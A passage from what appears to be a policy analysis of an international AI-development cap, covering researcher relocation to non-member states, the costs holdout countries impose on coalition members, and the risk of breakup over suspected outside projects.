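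Researchers can also move to non-member states. The team would arrest those who did dangerous research in breach of the rules, even if they had moved, and would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling there. Governments already restrict some nuclear and weapons experts, but there are more AI researchers, and many work far from their home countries. A democracy would find it difficult to stop researchers from leaving if they had done nothing wrong.

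Holdouts can weaken the coalition without building anything dangerous. Members have to monitor each one, and the cost per member is highest at the beginning, when there are few members and many outsiders. The team expects the United States and China to carry much of that cost. Companies in non-member countries could sell AI services more cheaply because they would not pay for inspections or safety work, and companies in member countries would then lobby their governments to leave or never to join. Import bans would protect the members' own markets but not their sales elsewhere.

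A suspected project outside the coalition could also cause the coalition to break up. Members would have little reason to abandon the cap if they were sure they could stop the project, but if they were unsure, those with large stocks of chips might restart their own programs as insurance. This is another reason to bring in as many chip-owning states as possible before the cap begins. However, each year spent waiting for them leaves more chips in more countries and reduces the number needed for such a project.
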